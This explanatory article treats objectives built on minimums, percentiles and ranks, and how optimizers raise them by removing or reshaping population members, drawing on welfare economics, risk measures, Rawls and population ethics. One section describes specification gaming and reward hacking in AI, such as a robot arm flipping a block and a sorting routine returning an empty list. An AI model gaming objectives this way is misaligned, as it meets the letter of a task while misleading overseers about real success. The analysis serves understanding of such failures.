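# Objectives based on rank or extremes, and how optimizers meet them by changing the population

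## What these objectives are and why people use them

Suppose the population {2, 5, 6, 7, 10} is the marks of five pupils on a test out of ten, and the goal is to raise the lowest score. A teacher could tutor the weakest pupil until the 2 becomes a 3, which raises the lowest score to 3. The teacher could instead take that pupil off the register, which leaves {5, 6, 7, 10} and raises the lowest score to 5, although no pupil has learned anything.

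Schools, hospitals, software teams and AI companies all work under objectives that score a group by its worst member, by a small tail of bad results, or by one member's place in a ranking. Whoever or whatever tries to raise such a score (the optimizer) can do so through some change to the population. The optimizer may be a person, an institution or a computer program, and the arithmetic is the same for each.

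### The terms

A population here is the set of elements that an objective scores, which can be people, software tests, tasks, groups of users or competing AI models. Each element has a score, and the objective uses all the scores to compute the quantity that the optimizer is trying to improve. The five pupils, with their scores, are Ada (2), Ben (5), Cleo (6), Dan (7) and Eve (10).

The minimum is the smallest score, here Ada's 2. It is the simplest extreme-value objective, meaning one that depends only on the worst or best element, or on a small tail. If Ben's score rose from 5 to 9, the minimum would still be 2.

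A percentile is a score that marks off a given share of the population. Textbooks differ on the details. The simplest rule takes the lowest score in the population that has at least the given percentage of elements at or below it. By that rule the 20th percentile of the five marks is 2, the 40th is 5, and the 50th, the median, is 6. (Much software interpolates between neighbouring scores instead, and one common method puts the 20th percentile at 4.4. The choice of rule hardly matters for thousands of elements. For five it matters a lot.)

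An ordinal rank is a position in the sorted list. Counting from the top, Eve is first, Dan second and Ada fifth. An element's percentile rank is the number of elements that score below it, plus half the number with the same score (including itself), divided by the size of the population and written as a percentage. Three pupils score below Dan, so Dan's percentile rank is (3 + 0.5) / 5, or 70%. This is different from a percentile, which is a mark, such as 5.

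Objectives that use either kind of rank are rank-based, meaning they depend on an element's position relative to the others, not on its score. If Dan improved from 7 to 9, he would still be second, with a percentile rank of 70%.

### Four ways to reshape a population

Reshaping the population means changing a score by removing, adding, regrouping or worsening elements instead of improving them. All four methods work on the five pupils.

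| Way | What happens | Effect on an objective |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | Ada leaves | The minimum rises from 2 to 5 |
| Regroup | Classes {2, 5} and {6, 7, 10} become {2, 10} and {5, 6, 7} | The average of the weaker class rises from 3.5 to 6 |
| Add | A new pupil with a 9 joins | The 20th percentile rises from 2 to 5 |
| Worsen | Eve's mark falls from 10 to 6 | Dan moves from second place to first |

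No pupil does better on the test in any of the four rows. The regrouping is perhaps the most striking, because all five pupils are still there with the same marks, yet the weaker class's average has risen from 3.5 to match the other class's.

Which changes to the population work depends on the objective. Adding members cannot raise a minimum, because a newcomer who scores below it lowers it and any other newcomer leaves it unchanged. Making an existing member worse cannot raise it either. Removing members can, and removing one who is alone at the bottom always does, because everyone left scores higher. Ranks can be changed in more ways. Dan comes first if Eve leaves or does badly. If five new pupils join and all score 1, Dan's ordinal rank stays at second, but Dan's percentile rank rises from 70% to 85%. Admitting weak pupils therefore helps a school that advertises Dan's percentile rank,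 but not one that advertises Dan's ordinal rank.

Regrouping people can have the same effect on the objective as removing them. If a school moves Ada into a category of pupils whose marks do not count, Ada still attends the school, but the minimum is calculated as if Ada had left.

Removing a low element can raise an average as well as a minimum. The average of the five marks is 6, and it rises to 7 when Ada leaves but only to 6.2 when the teacher tutors Ada up to a 3. The total, at least in this example, falls from 30 to 28 when Ada leaves and rises to 31 with the tutoring. The minimum differs from both because its value is set by a single element.

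### Why people choose them anyway

People have good reasons for using these objectives, and different reasons for each.

The usual argument for a minimum is that it protects the weakest. Suppose the school could raise Dan's mark from 7 to 10 by taking teaching time away from Ada, whose mark would drop to 0. The average would rise from 6 to 6.2. Someone who thinks that a gain for Dan cannot make up for a loss to Ada will want an objective that reflects the loss, as the minimum does. In political philosophy the corresponding rule is maximin, which most readers will know from John Rawls. As the philosopher Jacob Barrett defines it, one outcome is more just than another if its worst-off individual is better off than the other's.

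The other reason to use a minimum is to guard against catastrophe. Here the elements are the possible outcomes of one decision. Suppose the five numbers are equally likely outcomes of one policy, and another policy is certain to yield a 3. Maximin selects the certain 3 because its worst outcome is 3 instead of 2, although the first policy yields 6 on average. Giving up half the expected value to raise the worst outcome by one point seems like a poor trade, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks it usually is. His paper *Maximin* (2020) calls the rule a "terrible idea" for regulation in general, since it will probably reduce well-being.

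Sunstein allows exceptions. Eliminating the worst cases may make sense if they are very bad and fairly likely, or very unlikely but bad enough to dominate the expected value, though ordinary cost-benefit analysis can already reach that answer without maximin. Maximin is more useful where the probabilities have "fat tails", so that very bad outcomes are more likely than merely bad ones, and where nobody can assign probabilities at all, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, a later paper on the same question, warns that even then, eliminating the worst case can impose high costs, wipe out large benefits, or create uncertain risks of its own.

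A regulator who makes a disaster impossible has eliminated the worst possible outcome, which is a real achievement. A regulator who leaves the disaster out of the risk assessment improves the worst case on paper just as much but achieves nothing. When the objective concerns the worst-off person in a group, removing that person is hardly ever what anyone intended.

People also use percentiles because outliers barely move them. If a clerk types Eve's 10 as 1,000, the average jumps from 6 to 204 and the median stays at 6. The minimum is less robust, since one mistyped entry can determine it. A low percentile is a compromise that tracks the bottom of the group without depending on a single freak result. A school of 100 pupils that tracks its 5th percentile is tracking the fifth-lowest mark, however low the four marks below it are. Ignoring those four marks is useful if they are clerical errors,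 but a serious defect if they belong to children who have stopped learning.

Ranks need no common scale. Suppose one examiner marks five pupils out of ten and gives 2, 5, 6, 7 and 10. Another marks out of a hundred, more generously, and gives the same pupils 58, 71, 74, 80 and 95. It is hard to say what a 6 from the first examiner is worth in the second examiner's marks, but both put the pupils in the same order. The same applies to AI models, which developers compare on shared tests called benchmarks. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the ranking of image-recognition models largely carried over from one dataset to another, while their accuracy figures did not. A reader who wants to know which model is better can then trust the order more than the numbers. However, a ranking leaves out the distances between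 scores. In the first examiner's marks, the top pupil leads the second by three marks and the second leads the third by one, but in the ranking each lead is a single place.

### Two wider ideas: Goodhart's law and specification gaming

Reshaping a population belongs to a larger family of failures described by Goodhart's law, the saying that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who put forward the core idea in a 1975 article on monetary policy. The usual explanation is that the measure is a proxy, a stand-in for something harder to observe. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) reports that research on the subject commonly finds the gap between proxy and goal widening as an optimizer pushes harder. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) analyses bad cases in which pushing further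 worsens results on the goal itself.

AI researchers use the term "specification gaming" when a system satisfies the literal objective without achieving its intended purpose. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, give the example of a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over. They attribute such behaviour to the task specification rather than the learning algorithm, which worked correctly. Many writers now use "reward hacking" to mean much the same thing. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, applies that term to unintended strategies that score highly, and Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, describe systems that satisfy the letter of a task while violating its spirit.

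Striking Ada off the register fits both ideas, but it differs from many textbook cases of a failing proxy, in which the number stops being an accurate measure. When pupils cram for a test, for example, a mark of 7 no longer means what it used to. With Ada gone, every mark can still be accurate. Ben does know five marks' worth of the material, and 5 is the lowest mark in the class. Better tests would not help, because the problem is who is in the class.

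### "The worst" is a description, not a name

The failure is easy to miss partly because of how the goal is worded. "Raise the lowest score" refers to whoever happens to have the lowest score, even though it sounds as if it refers to Ada.

In philosophy of language, a rigid designator is a term that picks out the same object in every possible situation in which that object exists. Saul Kripke coined the phrase. Proper names are the standard example, and most descriptions are not rigid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rigid Designators* uses the example of Venus, also called Hesperus, which is ordinarily "the brightest non-lunar object in the evening sky". On an evening when a passing comet outshines Venus, that description picks out the comet, while "Hesperus" still picks out Venus.

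"Ada" works like "Hesperus", and "the lowest-scoring pupil" works like the description of the bright object. Once Ada has left, the lowest-scoring pupil is Ben, with 5. If Ben leaves too, it is Cleo, with 6. The school can go on like this until only Eve remains and the lowest mark is a perfect 10. The description refers to one of the remaining pupils at every stage, so the objective never becomes meaningless or raises an error, and it returns a higher number each time.

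An old joke also involves removing the last member of a group. In the version that the Wanganui Chronicle (1936) printed, a sailor warns a man newly arrived in New York never to ride in the last coach of a train, because that is where all the accidents happen. The man asks why they don't leave the last coach off. Doing so would obviously achieve nothing, because the next coach would become the last and the danger comes with being last. Ada's mark of 2, however, leaves with her. Ben then has the lowest mark, but his is higher than 2, so the minimum rises and the result looks like progress.

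The philosopher Anna Mahtani argues that, under uncertainty, the verdict on a policy can depend on whether people are designated by a name or by a description. *Names that contain multitudes* (Mahtani, 2024) gives the example of her colleague Dr Brown, who is also, unknown to her, her online chess opponent Nerdslayer. Mahtani expects Dr Brown to benefit if she stops playing and finishes their shared marking, but expects Nerdslayer to benefit if she plays on. A principle such as "choose the action that gives every individual higher expected welfare" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how to designate the individuals. Mahtani advises policymakers to ask how they are designating the people they have in mind, and whether another designation would change the decision.

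The school's problem involves no such uncertainty, since everyone knows who Ada is, but the question is just as useful there. Removing Ada raises the score of "the lowest-scoring pupil" by three marks, because that phrase now refers to a different pupil. Ada herself gains nothing and is probably harmed, and nothing changes for Ben, Cleo, Dan or Eve.

Objectives should sometimes refer to people by description rather than by name. A road-safety officer has no list of next year's accident victims and properly tries to reduce the injuries of the victims, whoever they turn out to be. The officer has little say over who fits that description. But a doctor who wants "my patients" to be as healthy as possible has a reason to accept healthy applicants and turn sick ones away, because the doctor chooses who becomes a patient.

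## Why removing the lowest element raises the score

If the marks are {2, 5, 6, 7, 10}, the teacher could tutor Ada from 2 to 3, tutor Ben from 5 to 9, or take Ada off the register. The table shows the result of each option under five objectives. One of them, the average of the worst 40% of marks, is the average of the lowest two when there are five pupils.

| Objective | At the start | Ada rises to 3 | Ben rises to 9 | Ada leaves |
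|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Average of the worst 40% | 3.5 | 4 | 4 | 5.4 |
| Median | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Mean | 6 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 7 |
| Total | 30 | 31 | 34 | 28 |

(With four pupils left, 40% of the class is 1.6 pupils, so Ben's 5 counts in full and Cleo's 6 counts for six-tenths. The median of four marks is, by the usual convention, halfway between the middle two.)

Removing Ada raises the score more than tutoring her does on every row except the total. On three rows, including the mean, it also raises the score more than Ben's four-mark improvement does. Different marks would change the size of these effects but not their direction.

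### The proof

Write n for the number of elements and F(t) for the share of them that score t or less. Three of the five pupils score 6 or less, so F(6) is 60%. Now delete one element with the lowest score. For any t from that score upward, the number of elements at or below t drops from nF(t) to nF(t) − 1, while the population drops from n to n − 1. The new share is

G(t) = (nF(t) − 1) / (n − 1).

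At t = 6 this gives (3 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 50%. The difference F(t) − G(t) equals (1 − F(t))/(n − 1), which is never negative because F(t) cannot exceed 1. Below the lowest score, both shares are zero. So at every threshold, the share of elements at or below it falls or stays the same. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance of the new distribution over the old.

Getting from distributions to objectives takes three assumptions. An objective is anonymous if it depends only on the list of scores and not on who has which. It is monotone if it never falls when some scores rise and none fall. And it is replication-invariant if it gives the same value when every element is duplicated the same number of times. The minimum, the mean, the median and the average of a worst fraction all qualify, and so do percentiles by the simple rule. (Interpolated percentiles can change slightly under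 duplication, but deleting the lowest element cannot lower the common ones either.)

Four copies of the original class and five copies of the class without Ada each give a list of 20 marks. By replication invariance, the copying doesn't change the objective's value for either class. When both lists are sorted from lowest to highest, the first four marks are 2s in the original list and 5s in the new one. Across all 20 places, the new mark is higher in ten and equal in the other ten. An anonymous and monotone objective therefore cannot give the new list a lower value. The same argument works for a population of n, with n − 1 copies of the original and n copies of what remains, because the inequality between F and G guarantees that no place gets worse.

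Both halves of this argument are standard in welfare economics. Saposnik (1981), in *Rank-dominance in income distributions*, proved that one income distribution has at least as high an income at every rank as another of the same size if and only if every anonymous, monotone welfare function gives it at least as high a value. Trannoy and Weymark (2007), in *Dominance Criteria for Critical-Level Generalized Utilitarianism*, use the copying step to extend a related theorem to populations of different sizes.

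Dominance does not imply that anyone gained. In Saposnik's example, two people with incomes of 2 and 4 end up with 5 and 3. In sorted order, the incomes rise from 2 and 4 to 3 and 5, so both places improve, although the second person lost income. Ada's removal is more extreme because no individual gains. An anonymous objective scores Ben in the bottom place exactly as it would score an Ada who had improved to a 5.

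The proof shows that the score cannot fall, and usually it rises. An objective that responds to every element, as the mean does, rises unless all the elements are equal. The minimum rises only if no other element had the same value as the deleted one. If k of the n elements are tied for lowest, the average of the worst fraction α rises exactly when α is greater than (k − 1)/(n − 1). For example, if two of the five pupils had a 2, that threshold would be 25%, so deleting one of them would raise the average of the worst 40% but not of the worst 20%.

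### The same result in finance and poverty measurement

Financial mathematicians reach the same conclusion by treating each element as an equally likely outcome of an investment. *Monetary Risk Measures* (Jia, Xia and Zhao, 2020) considers measures of risk that never rise when the investment pays more in every outcome and that fall by exactly the amount of any cash added. It notes that such a measure depends only on the probabilities of the payoffs if and only if it never rates a dominating investment as riskier. This dependence on probabilities alone takes the place of both anonymity and replication invariance, because copying every outcome equally often leaves the probabilities unchanged. Value at risk, essentially a low percentile, meets this condition, as does conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of a worst fraction. *Simplification of Risk Averse POMDPs with Performance Guarantees*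 (2024) lists agreement with dominance among CVaR's properties.

Kanbur and Mukherjee (2003), in *Premature Mortality and Poverty Measurement*, point out that when a poor person dies, every commonly used measure of poverty goes down. This is the closest published result to the deletion result, and Lefèbvre, Pestieau and Ponthiere (2016) call it the mortality paradox.

The effect can be larger for more refined poverty measures. The Foster–Greer–Thorbecke measures raise each poor person's shortfall, as a fraction of the poverty line, to a power α, then divide the sum by the size of the whole population. Suppose the poverty line is a pass mark of 6, so Ada and Ben count as poor. With α = 0, the measure is the share of pupils who fail, and removing Ada cuts it from 40% to 25%, a reduction of about 38%. With α = 1, which accounts for how far people fall below the line, the reduction is 75%. With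 α = 2, which gives extra weight to the largest shortfalls, it is 93%.

Economists developed the sensitive versions after Amartya Sen objected in 1976 that the plain share did not change when the poor became poorer. In this class at least, the more a measure reflects the depth of Ada's failure, the larger the fraction by which it falls when Ada is removed. As α grows without limit, the measure ranks populations by their poorest member alone, as maximin does, according to *Variable Populations and the Measurement of Poverty and Inequality* (Subramanian, 2012).

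The mean has the same fault. Removing an element with score s from a population of n with mean μ changes the mean by (μ − s)/(n − 1), so removing anyone below average raises it. Kanbur and Mukherjee quote the economist Tyler Cowen's remark that average utilitarianism cannot avoid recommending the death of everyone below the mean. A school that kept removing below-average students would end up with only Eve, as would one that kept removing students to raise its minimum score. In one respect the mean is more vulnerable than the minimum, since removing Ben raises the mean even while Ada is still in the class.

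Adding an element at the top has much the same effect. If a newcomer scores at least as high as everyone else, the share at or below any threshold t below the newcomer's score becomes nF(t)/(n + 1), which is never more than F(t). So no objective that meets the three conditions can fall. Hassoun (2010), in *Another Mere Addition Paradox?*, objects to this in poverty measurement. If a population of 100 poor people gains 100 rich ones, the share in poverty halves, although the same 100 people are still poor. One reply is that a country is poorer when a randomly chosen person there is more likely to be poor. That seems a fair description of what a percentage measures, but Hassoun hopes nobody will think poverty has fallen in such a case.

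### Why the total is different

The proof does not apply to the total because the total is not replication-invariant. Duplicating the class doubles its total from 30 to 60. Deleting an element with score s changes the total by −s, so the total falls whenever s is positive.

Removing a student raises the class total when that student's score is negative. If a test with penalties for wrong answers gave Ada −2, the class total would be 26. Tutoring Ada up by one mark would raise it to 27, and removing Ada would raise it to 28. Even without penalties, whether removal raises the total depends on where the scale puts its zero. If a school reported the marks {2, 5, 6, 7, 10} as points above or below 6, they would become {−4, −1, 0, 1, 4}, with a total of 0, and removing Ada would raise that to 4. Removing Ada raises the minimum and the mean by the same amount on either scale.

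In population ethics, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson's *Population Ethics and the Value of Life* (2005) sets zero welfare at a life exactly as good as one without any experiences. They discuss the principle that adding a person below that level, with nobody else affected, always makes things worse. Their scores cover whole lifetimes, which they consider essential to avoid counter-intuitive advice about ending lives. Some theories instead count only welfare above a critical level, at which adding a person makes things neither better nor worse.

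Subramanian argues that replication invariance is less harmless than most economists think, and Trannoy and Weymark say that anyone who adopts it implicitly treats population size as irrelevant. By the mean, for example, a thousand pupils who all score 9.9 are worse than Eve alone.

### What extremes add

The mean rises only if mostly low scorers leave. If one pupil leaves at random, the expected mean stays at 6, but the expected minimum rises from 2 to 2.6 because there is a one in five chance that the pupil is Ada. Further random departures raise it to 3.3, 4.2 and finally 6. *Concavity and Convexity of Order Statistics in Sample Size* (2021) shows that, for samples from any distribution, the expected minimum never rises as the sample grows, and each further element lowers it by no more than the one before. A league table of schools by lowest mark would therefore tend to favour small schools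 even without manipulation.

Extremes also give no credit for improving anyone but the worst, as Ben's column in the table shows for the minimum. Minimax fairness in machine learning has the same limitation, because it means choosing the model whose highest error rate for any group of people is as low as possible. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) points out that many models can tie on that criterion while treating the remaining groups very differently. It proposes then minimising the second-highest error, then the third. In the classroom, the equivalent rule would reward Ben's improvement once Ada's mark was fixed, but it would still reward deletion, since a class whose lowest mark is 5 beats one whose lowest mark is 2.

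A worse problem arises when the lowest element cannot improve. If no amount of teaching gets Ada past a 2, removing her is the only way to raise the minimum.

Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) studied a stuck score of this kind in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*. Their program learns by trial and error to move through a simulated maze. It earns 16 points for reaching the target and loses one point per step, up to 32. In 20% of runs, the short route has a guard who takes 32 points on average. The long route is better when routes are judged by the average of their worst 5% of runs. But the standard training method learns only from the worst 5% of each batch. In those runs the program met the guard or never reached the target, so it never learns from a successful trip by the long route.

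With the standard method, up to 90% of runs reached neither the guard nor the target, and all of these had the same low score. Improving the program slightly then made no difference to the worst 5%, and learning stopped. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success" and prove that it is hard to escape. If a share β of runs ties at the bottom and the objective covers a smaller share α, the chance of escaping within M training steps, with N runs in each, is at most M·exp(−2N(β − α)²). For a million steps of 400 runs, with α at 5% and β at 25%, that is less than one in ten million. Their method first learns from all the runs, then gradually narrows to the worst. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) adds a second training term that uses every run.

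The program in the maze could not erase its bad runs. Even if it could have, erasing one would not have raised the average of the worst 5%, because the other tied runs had the same score. In a batch of 400 with 360 tied at the bottom, it would have had to erase 358 of the tied runs to raise that average. Ties at the bottom give the score some protection against small deletions, which it lacks when one member alone is lowest, as Ada was.

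Noise can also keep the worst score low. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) warns that when a model has to do well on several sources of data, one very noisy source can dominate the worst case, leaving the others with almost no effect on training. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, instead score each source by regret, the gap between the model's error and the lowest error achievable there. In their example, one source is noise-free and the other has unavoidable error of 0.25. Ordinary worst-case training leaves a worst regret of 0.21, and minimising regret lowers it to 0.03. A teacher who knew that 2 was Ada's limit could likewise count her shortfall as zero and turn to Ben. But someone has to judge what each pupil can achieve, and a school that sets those limits itself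 could give up on pupils by setting their limits low, without removing them.

Deletion can also be a remedy. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a method called DORO, which discards a fraction of the training examples with the highest error because outliers tend to dominate the worst case. This is sensible if those examples are corrupted data, but the scores alone do not show whether they are.

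### Ranks

The deletion proof requires an anonymous objective, so it does not apply to an objective about Dan's rank. Dan's ordinal rank improves only when a stronger rival leaves or falls behind.

Newcomers who score below Dan raise Dan's percentile rank, and enough of them can bring it arbitrarily close to 100%. If w of them join, it rises from 3.5/5 to (3.5 + w)/(5 + w). Twenty-five newcomers raise it to 95% and 145 raise it to 99%, though Dan still has 7 marks and ranks behind Eve. If Eve leaves the original group, Dan's percentile rank rises to 87.5%. If Ada leaves instead, it falls to 62.5%, so a school that advertises Dan's percentile rank has a reason to keep Ada.

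Percentile ranks also cannot measure the progress of the class as a whole, because their average over all the pupils is always 50%, whatever the pupils learn.

### The empty population

The formula for G divides by n − 1, so it is undefined when only one element remains. If that element is also removed, the result depends on the objective.

"Every pupil passed" is false only if some pupil failed. In an empty class nobody failed, so the statement is true. Logicians call such statements vacuously true. A program that makes a sorting routine return an empty list exploits the same logic, since an empty list has nothing out of order.

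Mathematicians usually set the minimum of an empty set at infinity so that minimums combine consistently. The minimum of two classes together should be the smaller of their two minimums, and if one class is empty, that works only if its minimum is larger than any possible mark. Similarly, the total of an empty class is 0, because adding an empty class to another should not change the total. If every score is negative, 0 is also the highest total that deletion can reach. The mean of an empty class is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined.

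JavaScript returns infinity for the minimum of an empty list, while Python raises an error by default. Both return "true" for a check that every item in an empty list passes a test. An optimizer trying to raise a minimum may therefore cause an error when it deletes the last element, but one trying to make all elements pass gets a perfect result.

### When an optimizer deletes

Removing a pupil usually takes some effort, such as paperwork or an awkward meeting with parents. Suppose tutoring takes one hour per mark gained, removing a pupil takes three hours, and the teacher wants to raise the lowest mark to a target in as few hours as possible.

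Let p be the cost of raising a pupil's score by one mark and d the cost of deleting a pupil. Tutoring a pupil from mark x up to the target T costs p(T − x), so the teacher deletes the pupil if the shortfall, T − x, is greater than d/p, which is three marks here. If the two costs are equal, the teacher tutors the pupil.

| Target | Removed | Tutored | Hours | Hours if nobody leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
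| 4 | Nobody | Ada | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | Ada | Ben | 4 | 5 |
| 8 | Ada | Ben, Cleo, Dan | 9 | 12 |
| 10 | Ada, Ben, Cleo | Dan | 12 | 20 |

The teacher removes the pupils who are furthest behind, the ones the minimum was supposed to protect. A higher target leads the teacher to remove more of them. The model assumes that every pupil needs the same amount of tutoring to gain a mark, which understates the incentive to remove the weakest pupils if they improve more slowly. If Ada needs two hours of tutoring per mark, the teacher removes Ada once the shortfall exceeds a mark and a half. If Ada cannot improve at all, the teacher removes Ada however much effort that takes.

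Removing Ada raises the minimum from 2 to 5, which would otherwise take three hours of tutoring. A school judged on its minimum therefore gains from removing her if doing so takes less than three hours. Removing her also raises the mean from 6 to 7, which would otherwise take five hours of tutoring, so a school judged on its mean would spend more time on removing her than one judged on its minimum. A school judged on its total would not remove her even if it took no time, because the total would fall by 2.

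These figures include only the teacher's time, not Ada's own loss. If the school had to spend at least eight hours on each removal, tutoring a pupil would never take longer than removing them, whatever the target, because nobody in this class is more than eight marks short of a 10.

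## Measuring the worst-off when people can die or never be born

A pupil removed from a school's register still exists and may appear on another school's, but a society's membership changes through births and deaths as well as migration. Anyone who judges a society by its worst-off members therefore has to decide how births and deaths affect that judgment. Philosophers and economists have found this surprisingly hard.

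### Rawls's difference principle

The best-known rule of this kind is the difference principle, which the American philosopher John Rawls set out in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). It permits social and economic inequalities only if they are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society. It applies only where a society already meets two higher-ranked requirements, equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity.

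Rawls measures advantage by the share of primary goods a person can reasonably expect over a complete life. Primary goods are the things citizens need whatever their plans in life, such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth. In a society with secure liberties and fair opportunities, the least advantaged are the income class with the lowest expectations. To apply the principle, one compares the feasible ways of organising the economy and picks the one under which the least advantaged do best.

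The worst-off need not be the same people under every arrangement. Rawls noted in *Justice as Fairness* (2001) that "the least advantaged" is not, in Kripke's term, a rigid designator. It refers to whoever is at the bottom under the arrangement in question. Rawls did not consider this a defect, because he thought a principle of justice should not favor particular named people. In his view, a principle that protects whoever is at the bottom expresses concern for everyone.

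Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, argues that this undermines Rawls's own case. Rawls defends the difference principle partly on the ground that, under it, the better-off are not better off to the detriment of the worse-off. Otsuka replies that a detriment has to be a detriment to a particular person. Suppose Ann earns $75,000 and Ben $40,000. One reform would raise Ann to $100,000 and Ben to $50,000. Another would raise Ben to $100,000 and lower Ann to $50,000. The top and bottom incomes are the same after either reform, so a rule defined by positions cannot distinguish them, although Ann gains $25,000 from one and loses $25,000 from the other. Otsuka accepts the difference principle but thinks its justification has to compare how particular people fare under each arrangement.

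Ann and Ben both exist under either reform. If Ben died instead, and Ann's income stayed the same, the lowest income would rise from $40,000 to $75,000, so by that measure his death would be better than either reform.

### Who belongs to the least advantaged

Most writers treat the difference principle as leximin, which compares the worst-off individuals and breaks ties by the next worst-off, but Rawls had a group in mind. Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006), in *Who are the least advantaged?*, quote him denying that the least advantaged are "literally the worst off individual". He suggested drawing the line at half the median income and wealth, or at the unskilled worker's average, and conceded that any choice would be somewhat ad hoc. Gains and losses within the group can then offset each other, but gains to people above the line cannot make up for a loss to the group.

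Tungodden and Vallentyne define the least advantaged group by a cutoff. In each alternative X, the group is everyone whose benefits are strictly below a level c(X), which may be a fixed amount or depend on the distribution. Their basic condition is that if everybody has at least as much in X as in Y, the cutoff in X must not be lower than in Y.

They then show that defining the worst-off group by a relative cutoff gives much the same results as defining it as a single person. Suppose the cutoff is the average, and three people could have either (1, 2, 12) or (1, 3, 5). The averages are 5 and 3, so the group is the first two people in the first case and only the first person in the second. Counting each person's benefits only up to the cutoff gives 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 against 1 + 3 + 3 = 7, which favours (1, 2, 12). But nobody who is in the group in either case does better under (1, 2, 12), and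 the second person does worse, so the difference principle has to favour (1, 3, 5). Their general result covers relative cutoffs that exclude the best-off and would include everyone else if the best-off were rich enough. With such a cutoff, the principle never prefers an alternative that lowers the bottom position, provided that judgements of "more just" never run in a circle. A fixed cutoff leaves more room for trade-offs. With a line at 10, counting benefits up to the line favours (1, 10, 10) over (2, 9, 9), by 21 to 20, although the worst-off person has less.

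All of this assumes a fixed population. Tungodden and Vallentyne set aside the case in which people's existence depends on the choice, calling it much more complex. To see the difficulty, suppose a society consists of Ada, Ben, Cleo, Dan and Eve, with benefits of 2, 5, 6, 7 and 10. If the cutoff is the average, the least advantaged are Ada and Ben, who average 3.5. Without Ada, the cutoff rises to 7, the group becomes Ben and Cleo, and its average is 5.5. If the cutoff is half the median, the group is Ada alone. Without her, the cutoff is 3.25 and everyone is above it, so no one counts as least advantaged.

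### Counting whole lives

One way to keep deaths from raising the minimum is to score whole lives instead of current conditions. A person who dies at thirty then stays on the list, usually with a lower score than they would otherwise have had. If an early death cuts Ada's lifetime benefits from 2 to 1, the minimum falls from 2 to 1 instead of rising to 5.

Parfit (1986), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, applies the same reasoning to averages. He notes that some economists apply the principle that a higher average is better only to the lives in progress at any one time. That version implies that it would have been better if everyone except the best-off had "just dropped dead". Parfit's version averages how well people's lives go as wholes, so an early death lowers the average if the rest of that person's life would have been worth living.

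Whole-life scores are a substantial improvement, and they are close to Rawls's measure, which is expectations over a complete life. But they still leave out people who are never born, who have no life to score.

### Maximin for populations of different sizes

The simplest way to extend maximin is to ignore population size and compare the worst-off person in each population. Bossert (1990) proposed a rule of this type in *Maximin welfare orderings with variable population size*. Under this rule, a population of one person with a welfare of 51 is better than a population of ten billion in which one person has 50 and everyone else has 100. Adding a person whose welfare is below the current minimum therefore always makes things worse, however good that person's life would be.

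Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1996), in *Leximin population ethics*, studied a rule with a critical level, at which an extra person counts as neither a gain nor a loss. The rule compares populations of different sizes by adding imaginary people at the critical level to the smaller one until the sizes match, which by definition makes it neither better nor worse, and then applying leximin.

This rule errs in the other direction. Suppose the critical level is 10, and compare ten billion people at 100 with ten billion and one people at 10.01. The rule pads the first population with one imaginary member at 10. The lowest welfare in the second is 10.01, so the rule ranks the second higher, even though it adds only one person and leaves everyone else barely above the critical level instead of at 100.

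Whether critical-level leximin ranks a society as better or worse without Ada depends on the critical level, which replaces her 2 when she is absent. If the level is 0, her absence makes the society worse. If it is 3, her absence makes the society better. In general, the rule counts a person's absence as an improvement exactly when that person would be below the critical level.

Zuber (2018) argues in *Population-adjusted egalitarianism* that maximin follows from premises that look much milder. One is that a well-off person should accept a small enough loss if sufficiently many worse-off people gain, however little each of them gains, as long as the well-off person remains at least as well off as they are. Another is that if two groups each do at least as well under one alternative as under another, so do the two groups combined. Together with equal treatment of everyone and a preference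 for gains that reach all, these premises give absolute priority to the lowest position. The proof combines many small sacrifices, and limiting the size of each does not limit their total. Someone who wants to resist maximin therefore probably has to reject the premise about small sacrifices or the one about combining groups.

Zuber's own rule, population-adjusted maximin, takes the lowest welfare in a population, e, and multiplies it by a weight that depends on the number of people, n:

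V = κₙ × e if e is positive, and V = e if e is zero or negative.

A welfare level of zero means a life exactly at the border of being worth living. The weight κ₁ is 1, and the weights never fall as the number of people, n, grows. If every weight is 1, the rule is Bossert's. If κₙ = n, the rule multiplies the lowest welfare by the number of people, much as total utilitarianism multiplies the average. An intermediate family of weights, κₙ = (1 − θⁿ)/(1 − θ) with θ between 0 and 1, grows with n but levels off. The table uses θ = ½, so the weights are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2.

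| Population | Lowest welfare | Value if every weight is 1 | Value if θ = ½ | Value if κₙ = n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 person | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 people | 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| 1,000 people | 6.5 | 6.5 | 13 | 6,500 |

The ranking depends on the weights. Constant weights favour the lone person, weights equal to n favour the thousand, and the middle family of weights favours the three.

The choice of weights determines whether population-adjusted maximin leads to what Parfit named the repugnant conclusion. This is the claim that for any population of ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better, even if its members had lives barely worth living. Zuber proves that population-adjusted maximin avoids this conclusion if and only if the weights have an upper bound. With θ = ½, every weight is below 2, so no population of any size whose worst-off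 member is at 6 or less can be better than one person at 12.

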